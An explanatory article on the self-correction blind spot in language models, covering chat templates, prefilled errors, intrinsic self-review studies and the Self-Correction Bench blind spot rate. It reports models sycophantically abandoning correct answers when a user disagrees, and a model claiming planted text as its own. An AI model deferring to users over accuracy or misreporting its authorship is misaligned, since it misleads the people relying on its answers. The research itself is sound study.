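# Why language models miss errors in their own output that they catch elsewhere

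## How a model comes to read its own text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often fail to correct a mistake in text they have written but correct the same mistake when it appears in a user's message, a software tool's output or a new conversation. Most experiments on this gap used models released between 2023 and 2025. The gap affects how far people can rely on a model to check its own work.

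*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a minimal example. A user asks for the answer to 1 + 1. Tsui wrote "The answer is 3." into the model's reply and let the model continue. The model ended its turn without correcting the error. When Tsui instead put the same sentence in the user's message, directly after the question, the model replied that 3 was wrong and the answer was 2.

The same model did the sum correctly in the second run, so weak arithmetic cannot explain the first result. Knowing what a conversation looks like after software converts it into model input helps explain what changed between the two runs.

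### One sequence, with labels

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it reads the whole sequence so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. The model cannot delete what it has written, so it can only correct a false statement by writing more, for instance "Wait, that is wrong".

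Chat models work this way too, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains one of the standard software libraries for running them. A chat starts as a list of messages, each with a role. The system role holds standing instructions, the user role holds what the person typed, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. Many systems add a tool role for material such as search results and program output. The chat template then turns the list into a single sequence, with special marker tokens to show where each message begins and whose it is. Formats can differ even between chat models built from the same base model. For example, one model has instruction tags around each user message, while another built from the same base has a speaker tag in front of every message.

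Only these markers separate one speaker from another. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue writing the user's message.

Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* (2025) describes the input to each turn as containing all the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies. When the user writes again, the model therefore reads its previous answer as text under the assistant label, in the same sequence as the user's words.

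In most research on self-correction, then, a model's "own text" means text under the assistant label, whoever wrote it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, defend this usage, arguing that a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is its context. They also tested how much the label affects models. They gave 25 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the same message as an assistant message, a user message and a system message. In 13 models, internal activity distinguished the assistant version from the other two. When asked who had written the messages, only seven models could tell their own from the others. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for text under its own label and at most 0.07 for the rest.

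Twelve models showed neither sign. The label may therefore affect some models much more than others, which is reason enough for some caution about results from a single model family.

### Prefill, and who really wrote the text

The sentence "The answer is 3." was a prefill, text that an experimenter or developer writes into the model's turn and that the model treats as the start of its own reply. Developers used prefills long before anyone planted errors with them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended them for forcing a reply into a fixed format or keeping a role-played character consistent. Normally the software closes the last message and opens a new assistant turn. For a prefill, Hugging Face explains, it removes the closing marker so that the model continues the unfinished message.

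Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and their templates often keep this working in a separate field. A prefill in the answer field ends the working before the model has produced any, while a prefill in the reasoning field leaves it open. An experimenter who plants an error in a reasoning model's answer therefore also removes the place where the model would normally check itself.

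Some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, do not accept prefills, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Tsui worked mainly with open models because most closed ones did not allow the necessary control. These restrictions are one reason why the evidence on planted errors comes more from open and older models.

Researchers use two terms from reinforcement learning to describe where a text actually came from, as distinct from how it is labeled. In that field, a "policy" is a system's rule for choosing what to do next. On-policy text is text that the model under test generated. Off-policy text is text that a person or another model wrote and an experimenter placed before the model. Either kind can be labeled as the model's own or as someone else's. For example, an error planted in the assistant's turn is off-policy even though it is labeled as the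 model's, and a model's real answer is still on-policy when it is pasted into a user message.

Tsui plants errors rather than relying on those models make unaided, because natural errors are ambiguous. A model that leaves one uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. Collecting only errors that a model made and left uncorrected also creates a selection problem, because it fixes the model's success rate within that turn at zero before the experiment starts. Planting "1 + 1 = 3" avoids both problems, because the experimenter can confirm separately that the model rejects the claim when a user makes it.

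There is good evidence, however, that planted text does not affect a model quite as its own text does. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how confident a model's next-token predictions were as it read different texts. It used entropy, the sum of −p log p over all possible next tokens, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few candidates. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other models. Each answer appeared in an assistant turn, in a user turn, and with no template. Entropy was lowest on the model's own answers in all three formats, and the assistant label lowered it further. The base version of the same model, before its training as an assistant, showed no special response to its own text and only a modest one to the formatting. The effect was roughly absent in models of about 2 billion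 parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

Authorship and label therefore each leave a trace of their own, and a planted error carries only the label.

It is less clear whether models notice this in a way they can report. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then planted text favouring the opposite choice, as half-finished reasoning, as roughly the first 25 words of an answer, or as a complete earlier turn. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether any of its text had come from outside, it caught between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. With the most helpful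 prompting, it caught 95% of the planted reasoning.

When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and told the model to continue, the 14 models they tested almost never commented on the replacement unprompted, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

Some of this detection also relied on superficial cues. A testing tool had left hidden tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as its reason for saying it hadn't written the text. When the researchers removed the tags, how often Opus 4.5 denied writing the messages changed substantially.

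In 25% of the trials with planted reasoning, and 28% of those with a planted earlier turn, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference while still claiming the inserted text as its own. A model can evidently drop a sentence because it is out of character. This complicates the study of errors, because if the sentence is a planted falsehood, dropping it may look from outside just like the result of a check.

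### Noticing, finding, repairing

Correction involves three separate tasks. Suppose a model adds up a bill over ten lines and writes on the fourth that 3 × 4 = 14. It first has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps because the total looks too high. It then has to trace the error to the fourth line. Finally, it has to replace 14 with 12 and redo every later line that used the 14.

Each of these can fail even when the others would have succeeded, and researchers have disagreed about which one usually fails. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University, who had surveyed the field with colleagues, identified noticing errors as the bottleneck. Kamoi added that many of the published successes involved tasks with obvious answers, so wrong ones were easy to spot. Tsui cites Kamoi's work for the view that noticing is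 the bottleneck, along with a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues that found the difficulty was in finding the error.

Most experiments measure how often the model's final answer is right, but a wrong answer can result from a failure at any of the three stages. The 1 + 1 case is useful partly because it leaves fewer possible explanations. It contains only one statement, so the model doesn't have to search for the error, and the correction is trivial. If the error remains, the model either didn't notice it or noticed it and didn't act.

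### Three settings for a check

The same model can meet the same error in quite different circumstances, and the literature often calls all of them "self-correction".

The model may come to read its own text while continuing the same turn. The false line is only a few tokens back, and nobody has asked for a check. To correct it, the model has to interrupt what it is writing. Examples include the 1 + 1 case with the prefill and a reasoning model that stops halfway through its working to reconsider.

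The model may also review the error in a later turn, when a new message asks it to check its working. The whole conversation is still there, and the old answer still carries the assistant label, but the model now has an explicit request to find mistakes and a new turn in which to do it. Tsui notes that most studies of self-correction prompt the model in several steps like this.

The text a model can reread in a later turn has changed over time. In 2025, Anthropic's interface automatically removed a model's reasoning from earlier turns, so a Claude model reviewing its answer could see the answer but not the reasoning behind it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 keep that reasoning in context, provided the developer's software sends it back unaltered. If the conversation passes to a model that cannot read the reasoning,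 the interface leaves it out. Two experiments that both used the prompt "check your answer" may therefore have given the model very different material to check, which matters when comparing old results with new ones.

Finally, a model can judge its text in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains the text but not the history that produced it. The text usually arrives in a user message or as tool output. The original request may be missing, along with the false starts and the reasoning. People still describe this as a model reviewing "its own" work because the same model wrote it, though no label in the new conversation marks the text as the model's.

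Moving an error from one setting to another changes several things at once: the label, the presence of a request, the break between turns, and the surrounding history. Even Tsui's closely matched comparison does not isolate any one of them. When "The answer is 3." moved into the user's message, its label changed, but the model also began a new turn instead of continuing one. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate role from position, and limits the conclusions to conversational role, not authorship.

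This raises the questions of why the setting changes which errors a model catches, and how much each difference between settings contributes. The answers matter to developers because the remedy depends on the cause. If the model misses errors because nobody asked it to check, asking should be enough. If the label or the conversation history is the cause, the text may have to be moved to a new conversation.

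Suppose a model opens a file in a new conversation and immediately points out a bug it wrote there an hour ago. This shows that the model can recognise the bug when someone asks it to look and the old conversation is no longer in its context. It does not establish that the model had that information in any usable form while it was writing the file, which is a further claim with weaker and stronger versions.

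## Asking a model to check itself without outside information

The simplest way to get a model to correct its errors is to send one more message asking it to check its answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information, such as search results, program output, or a hint from a person or another model. The method takes little extra computation, but it can do harm as well as good, because a model that reviews a right answer may replace it with a wrong one.

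### What a review has to achieve

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it spoils a share *f* of the right ones and repairs a share *c* of the wrong ones. Its accuracy after the review is then

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Out of 1,000 questions, a model with *a* = 0.90, *f* = 0.03 and *c* = 0.20 starts with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. During review, it changes 27 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20 wrong ones, which leaves 893 right. Accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.893, even though the rate at which the model corrects wrong answers is nearly seven times the rate at which it changes right ones to wrong.

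The model that starts at 90% accuracy loses accuracy because it has nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct. If *a* is a model's initial accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and *f* the share of its right answers that it spoils, a review raises accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold is 1 at 50% accuracy, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A model with the same *f* and *c* that started at 60% would gain about six points.

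Solving the same inequality for *a* shows that a review helps when initial accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 0.87 in this example. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if the two rates stay fixed and the model keeps reviewing, its accuracy approaches that value from any starting point. A model that starts at 60% rises towards 87%, and one that starts at 90% falls towards it. They measured the two rates in a single round of review and used them to predict the next several rounds, and the predictions closely matched real accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. They warn that the real process may be much more complicated than two constant rates.

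Much of the dispute over self-correction comes down to how large *f* and *c* are, and what changes them.

### The answer key in the early results

In 2023, several groups reported that models improved a great deal when prompted to criticise and revise their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined two of these methods, RCI and Reflexion. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered the question again with the feedback in view. It could go through the review and the new answer up to twice.

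They used three sets of questions on which the original studies had reported gains: GSM8K, which has grade-school maths problems; CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 answered every question in the first two sets. To save money, they gave GPT-4 a random sample of 200 questions from each. Both models answered 100 questions from HotpotQA.

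The original studies used the correct answers, or "oracle labels", to decide when to stop, so the model never reviewed a first answer that was right. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this rule. The table gives the percentage of right answers, and the last column shows the result after two rounds.

| Model and questions | First answer | Review only if wrong | Review every answer |
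|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

In the formula, the answer key sets *f* to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. The key also reveals information, because the model reviews an answer only when it is wrong, which rules out one of the five options on a question. Guessing a new option at random in each of the two rounds would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% that the model reached. Most of that gain therefore requires no ability to find errors.

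Results with an answer key can still serve as an upper limit on how well a model can correct itself without one. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reasons that if a small model fails to improve even with access to the right answers, it will also fail without them.

Without the answer key, every score in the table fell. The drop was extreme for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options often being related to the question, so that asking the model to find problems can push it from a good option to one of these. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it did change an answer, it more often changed a right one to wrong than a wrong one to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

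Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which earlier work had made self-checking look more effective than it was. One was to start with an unclear prompt. In one task, a model had to write text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original instructions did not make clear that every concept was required. The request for revision then pointed out the missing concepts, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When they added the word "ALL" to the first instruction, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and the same revision procedure lowered that to 75.1%.

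A model that answers, criticises its answer and answers again does several times the work of answering once, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues tested a related method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while taking the most common of nine independent answers, a technique called self-consistency, reached 88.2%.

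The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found the same faults throughout the field. Some studies relied on information no real user would have, and others started with needlessly poor answers. The second group included work that put wrong labels in the examples for the first attempt and correct ones in the examples for the revision. Outside these two groups, the survey found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction in general tasks.

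Kamoi and colleagues did find some tasks where models could correct themselves without outside information. If a user asks for politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately, and each check is easier than producing the list. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. Self-correction relies on the assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that, for the models of the time, this held only where checking was exceptionally easy.

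### Finding an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models on finding errors separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five, human annotators with no special expertise marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly.

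Language models did far worse. To score a point, a model had to name the exact step with the first mistake or state correctly that there was none. GPT-4 scored highest, at 52.9% overall. It was checking another model's work, so its difficulty cannot have come from treating the text as its own.

Checking more thoroughly also produced more false alarms. When Tyen and colleagues had models examine each step in turn, with written reasoning, the models reported mistakes in more of the solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. In a self-correction procedure, these false alarms would tend to raise *f*.

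For the repair test, the researchers supplied the true location of the error. Software deleted the wrong step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then rewrote that step, with up to eight attempts to produce something different, and completed the solution. On the object-tracking puzzles, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% when the software restarted from a random step. On word sorting, it corrected 24%, compared with 12% from a random step.

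Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding mistakes. The evidence for this is good, since giving the model the true location of a mistake worked better than giving it a random location in all five tasks. Their claim that models can correct errors once given the location needs more qualification. Even with the location, between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong, depending on the task. The procedure also helped the model by removing the faulty step from the context and rejecting exact repetitions of it.

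Their calculations show that the procedure's effect depends on the model's initial accuracy. On object tracking, it changed 6.7% of right answers to wrong ones, usually because the solution contained a mistake but had reached the right answer anyway. Accuracy would have risen to 68.6% if the model had started at 50%, but fallen to 92.8% if it had started at 99%.

Later work suggests that models struggle to locate errors even with a lot of help. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models that were given a correct reference solution still had trouble finding where a student's solution went wrong.

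*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) appears at first to contradict Tyen and colleagues. Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, collected their wrong solutions, and tested separately whether each model identified its solutions as wrong and whether it could correct them.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | Corrected with a location hint |
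|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Li reports that location hints hurt every model, but the models generated the hints themselves. If models are poor at finding errors, many hints gave the wrong location, and following one could easily make things worse. Li's result is therefore compatible with what Tyen and colleagues found using true locations. Li's claim is also too broad, since DeepSeek corrected eight of its 30 wrong solutions with hints and five without.

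Li also found that the weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than the strongest one. The proposed explanation is that a strong model avoids easy slips, so its remaining errors are deeper, such as misreading the problem. In Li's data, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. The explanation is plausible, and it would put strong models at a further disadvantage, because the required ratio of *c* to *f* rises with accuracy while *c* itself falls.

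The evidence for it is thin, though. With only 30 errors from DeepSeek, the margins of uncertainty for the three correction rates overlap, and the models themselves classified the errors by type. The recognition figures also call for caution because Li asked the models only about wrong solutions, so a model that called nearly everything wrong would have scored very well.

### How readily a model changes its answer

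An instruction to review can also act as a hint that the answer was wrong. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with the FlipFlop experiment. A model answered a classification question, such as whether an argument contained a logical fallacy. A simulated user then challenged the answer, and the model either confirmed or changed it. If the reply was unclear, the user asked for a final answer. The experiment included 67,640 conversations across ten models, seven tasks and five different challenges.

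On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. All ten models got worse. The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points after a bare "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

The first challenge only asks the model to reconsider, whereas in the second the user disagrees with its answer. The user in this experiment disagreed whether or not the answer was right, so a model that deferred to the user would abandon right answers. Laban and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. The 17-point average therefore mixes poor checking with deference, and the 8.1-point figure is the better guide to the effect of a neutral request.

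However, every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about three to one. But 88.4% of its original answers were right, so it needed a ratio of more than seven to one to break even, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. A model can be better than chance at telling which of its answers are doubtful and still lower its accuracy by changing them.

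Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, turned the two rates into standard measures. Their "Confidence Level" is the probability that a right answer survives the review, or 1 − *f*, and their "Critique Score" is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, or *c*. They measured both in 11 models, and their review prompt simply asked the question again. Converted into *f* and *c*, four of their results on GSM8K look like this:

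| Model | Accuracy before and after | *f* | *c* | Ratio *c*/*f* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% → 78.1% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% → 84.0% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% → 92.1% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% → 95.9% | 0.1% | 7.5% | about 75 | 22.3 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones by this ratio. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose while GPT-4 Turbo's fell because GPT-4 Turbo started with more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B corrected very few of its wrong answers, but its accuracy rose slightly because it kept nearly all its right ones.

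These measurements also give mixed support to Li's idea that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors. On GSM8K, repair rates were lower for the larger Qwen and DeepSeek models than for the smaller ones, and lower for GPT-4 Turbo than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the larger Llama model had a higher rate than the smaller one. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 49.6% of its errors and GPT-3.5 Turbo repaired 20.5%.

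Yang and colleagues then tried to improve the results by changing the prompt for Llama3-8B. Across three datasets, when asked again, the model changed about 9% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 29% of its wrong answers. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered these rates to 4% and 15%, while one that encouraged criticism raised them to 32% and 49%. The prompts mostly affected how often the model changed its answers, with little sign that it had become better at choosing which ones to change. Yang and colleagues improved both rates together only by training the model further, and other groups have used reinforcement learning for the same purpose.

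### The case for the defence

Some researchers attribute the negative results more to the experiments than to the models. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blame biased wording and a high temperature in particular.

In one of their examples, whether GPT-3.5 kept a correct answer depended on the wording of the review prompt. Asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, the model correctly chose "field". When told to review its answer and "find problems" with it, the model noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

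Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model reviewing a correct answer gives "yes, this is right" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. It will then reject the correct answer 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it will reject the answer about 16% of the time, and at zero it will always pick the more likely option and keep the answer. In general, if the probability of "yes" is α at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is α^(1/*T*) / (α^(1/*T*) + (1 − α)^(1/*T*)). A high temperature can therefore lead a model to reject a correct answer by chance, even when it gives "yes" the higher probability.

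Liu and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks at zero temperature. With the "find problems" wording, average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 73.8% to 62.1% for Llama 3.1. With neutral wording, both models scored slightly above their original accuracy, at 89.7% and 74.8%, and GPT-3.5 and Mistral also gained about one point each.

This shows convincingly that wording caused much of the damage in some earlier experiments. Temperature explains less, because Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but zero for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, which lost accuracy too. They had even told these last two models to assume that their answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Liu and colleagues reply that mentioning correctness at all can bias a model, and their own intermediate prompt, which mentioned it, also lowered the average for three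 of the four models.

A one-point gain that depends on such careful wording of the prompt may not justify two more calls to the model. The gain also may not come from checking. Liu and colleagues compare self-correction to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one test, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without reasoning first. A review in which it reasoned before judging the answer raised the score to 75.92%, but it also scored 75.92% when it reasoned from the start and had no review. In that case, the review only made up for the reasoning missing from the first attempt.

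Huang and colleagues had asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. Liu and colleagues answer that models sometimes produce wrong answers despite having the relevant knowledge, and that generating more text gives them another chance to use it. This is a reasonable explanation of how a second attempt could help, even if the model found no error in the first.

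### Where a second look helps

The most recent broad test had more favourable results. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Pro, all at zero temperature. The tasks were chosen because there was a clear way a second look could help.

The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition on a list is met. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but verifying one only requires checking each condition. After a review, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

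These gains came with very few new errors. Haiku corrected about 73% of its wrong SAT answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. The same model can therefore review its own work very well on one task and poorly on another.

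Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard. They had two other language models rate its 23 subtasks by how much reasoning they needed and how easy their answers were to verify. Average gains correlated positively with both ratings, at 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of verification. Review helped most on logic puzzles about who lives in which house (a gain of 16 points) and hurt most on film recommendations (a loss of 4 points). This fits the exceptions in the survey by Kamoi and colleagues and extends them to a much wider range of tasks.

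Some of the gains, however, may come from giving the model more room to reason. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise" answering engine and give only a short answer or a letter, while the final prompt allowed it to think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no new information about the task, but the CommonSenseQA result from Liu and colleagues suggests that room to reason helps by itself. This is less of a concern for SAT. Extra reasoning could explain why the models solved more problems on the second attempt, but they almost never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which suggests that they could recognise a correct solution.

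The first prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. All five models scored higher after review, though the gain was statistically significant for only two. One of these, DeepSeek V3.1, rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, even though it changed about 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong answers. A model that starts that low has so many wrong answers that almost any reshuffling can raise its score, and a random guess among five options would be right 20% of the time. Such an improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model can identify its errors.

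For the strongest models in the study, the gains outside SAT were mostly small. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 84.0% to 85.1% on the multiple-choice reasoning questions and from 80.9% to 82.3% on the others. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself while working out its first answer, leaving fewer errors for a separate review to catch.

They also found needless revision in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a clue to lead a partner to certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A developer can watch for this without knowing the right answers, because a model that changes nearly everything is not picking out its mistakes.

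The prompts in this study also differed from a plain "check your answer" in that they did not present the answers as the model's own, although the model had written them. The SAT prompts called the model's earlier work a "proposed solution" and cast the model as a sceptical verifier. The Wordle and Hangman prompts attributed the guess to another player. The gains may therefore not carry over to a model that rereads text labelled as its own.

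## The same error in the model's turn and in the user's turn

In the experiments on review, a model that left a mistake in place may have been unable to correct it. To test this, a researcher has to show the model the same mistake coming from someone else. Tsui built a benchmark, a fixed set of test items, that does this. Each item has a wrong answer or a faulty solution, which appears with identical wording once in the model's own turn and once in the user's. Nobody asks the model to check anything, and it is scored on whether it goes on to give the right answer.

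### Two versions of every item

One item asks how many ways a Senate committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a circular table if the members of each party sit together. The planted solution correctly treats the parties as three blocks, which can go around the table in (3 − 1)! = 2 ways. It then gives the number of orders for the five Democrats as 5!/2 = 60, does the same for the Republicans, and ends with 2 × 60 × 60 × 1 = 7,200. But once a party's block is placed, its five members can sit in any of 5! = 120 orders, so the right answer is 2 × 120 × 120 × 1 = 28,800.

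In the internal version, the user's message contains only the question, and the faulty solution is a prefill in the assistant's turn. The model continues from the words "7200 ways." In the external version, the user's message contains the question followed by the same solution, and the model replies in a new assistant turn. The solution is written in the first person, so in the user's message it looks like someone thinking aloud. Neither version includes any comment on the solution.

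The items come from three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as 1 + 1, each with a short wrong answer.

GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors. To plant each error, Tsui gave a language model a problem, a correct worked solution, a step number and a type of mistake. The model had to put that mistake into that step and carry it through to a different final answer. In a separate prompt, Tsui then asked a model to follow the faulty reasoning to its conclusion, to check that it led to the wrong answer.

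The 448 faulty solutions in PRM800K-SC, including the one to the committee problem, contain mistakes that a language model made without being asked to. They come from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of model-written solutions to competition-style maths problems.

The main experiment covered 14 open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Mistral, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. They ranged from about 7 billion to several hundred billion parameters. None of them wrote out extended reasoning before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can do so, but Tsui turned that mode off.

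Another language model, given the right answer, graded the replies. For internal errors, it recorded whether the model had retracted its earlier text, admitted the mistake, reasoned correctly and reached the right answer. For external errors, it recorded whether the reply had the right answer and correctly critiqued the user's solution. Accuracy is the share of replies with the right answer, so a model that reaches 28,800 gets credit even if it never mentions the faulty step.

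The grading prompts differed slightly. For an internal error, the model had to have "finally provided" the right answer, while for an external error, the reply only had to contain it. This could favour the external version, though probably not by much, because most answers are single numbers.

### The blind spot rate

Let *E* be a model's accuracy after external errors and *I* its accuracy after the identical internal errors. The blind spot rate is

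1 − *I*/*E*.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.556 after external errors and 0.363 after internal ones. Its blind spot rate is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 0.35. The rate would be zero if the model did equally well on both, 1 if it never corrected internal errors, and negative if it did better on internal errors than on external ones.

The blind spot rate is the minimum share of the errors a model corrects in the user's turn that it leaves uncorrected in its own. Out of 1,000 errors, this model corrects 556 in the user's turn and 363 in its own. If all 363 are among the 556, it corrects the other 193, or 35% of the 556, only in the user's turn. If some of the 363 are not among the 556, the share is higher.

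The blind spot rate differs from the share of its own errors that a model misses. The model in the example leaves 637 of the 1,000 errors uncorrected in its own turn, or 64%, but its blind spot rate is 35%. An early version of the work confused the two when it described the average blind spot rate as the share of errors in their own output that models fail to correct.

A ratio also doesn't show how large the two accuracies are. The table shows results for eight of the models on PRM800K-SC, the set of real model-written solutions, with replies limited to 1,024 tokens.

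| Model | Accuracy, error in user's turn | Accuracy, error in model's turn | Difference in points | Blind spot rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 11.3 | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0% | 45.5% | 25.5 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 30.0 | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.5% | 25.4% | 45.1 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 45.8 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 16.1 | 89% |
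| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 8.3% | 67.1 | 89% |
| Mistral Small | 49.6% | 1.6% | 48.0 | 97% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B have the same blind spot rate, 89%, but Qwen3-32B could correct most of the 448 solutions when they were in the user's turn. It corrected about 338 there and only 37 in its own turn. Llama 3.1 8B corrected about 81 in the user's turn and 9 in its own. It failed on most of the solutions in both turns, probably because the maths was too hard for it. Its rate is also less certain, because five more corrections in its own turn would have lowered it to 83%.

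Ranking models by their blind spot rate can be misleading. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest rate in the table, yet Llama 4 Maverick corrected nearly twice as many errors in its own turn. Llama 3.3's rate is lower only because it did so poorly at correcting the user's errors. A developer who wants a model that corrects its own mistakes should look first at accuracy after internal errors, then use the blind spot rate to judge how much of the shortfall might be avoidable.

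When Tsui raised the length limit to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on external errors rose from 77.5% to 93.8%, presumably because the shorter limit had cut off some of its replies. Its accuracy on internal errors rose only from 47.5% to 50.9%, so its blind spot rate went up from 39% to 46%. No other model's accuracy changed by more than four points on either type of error.

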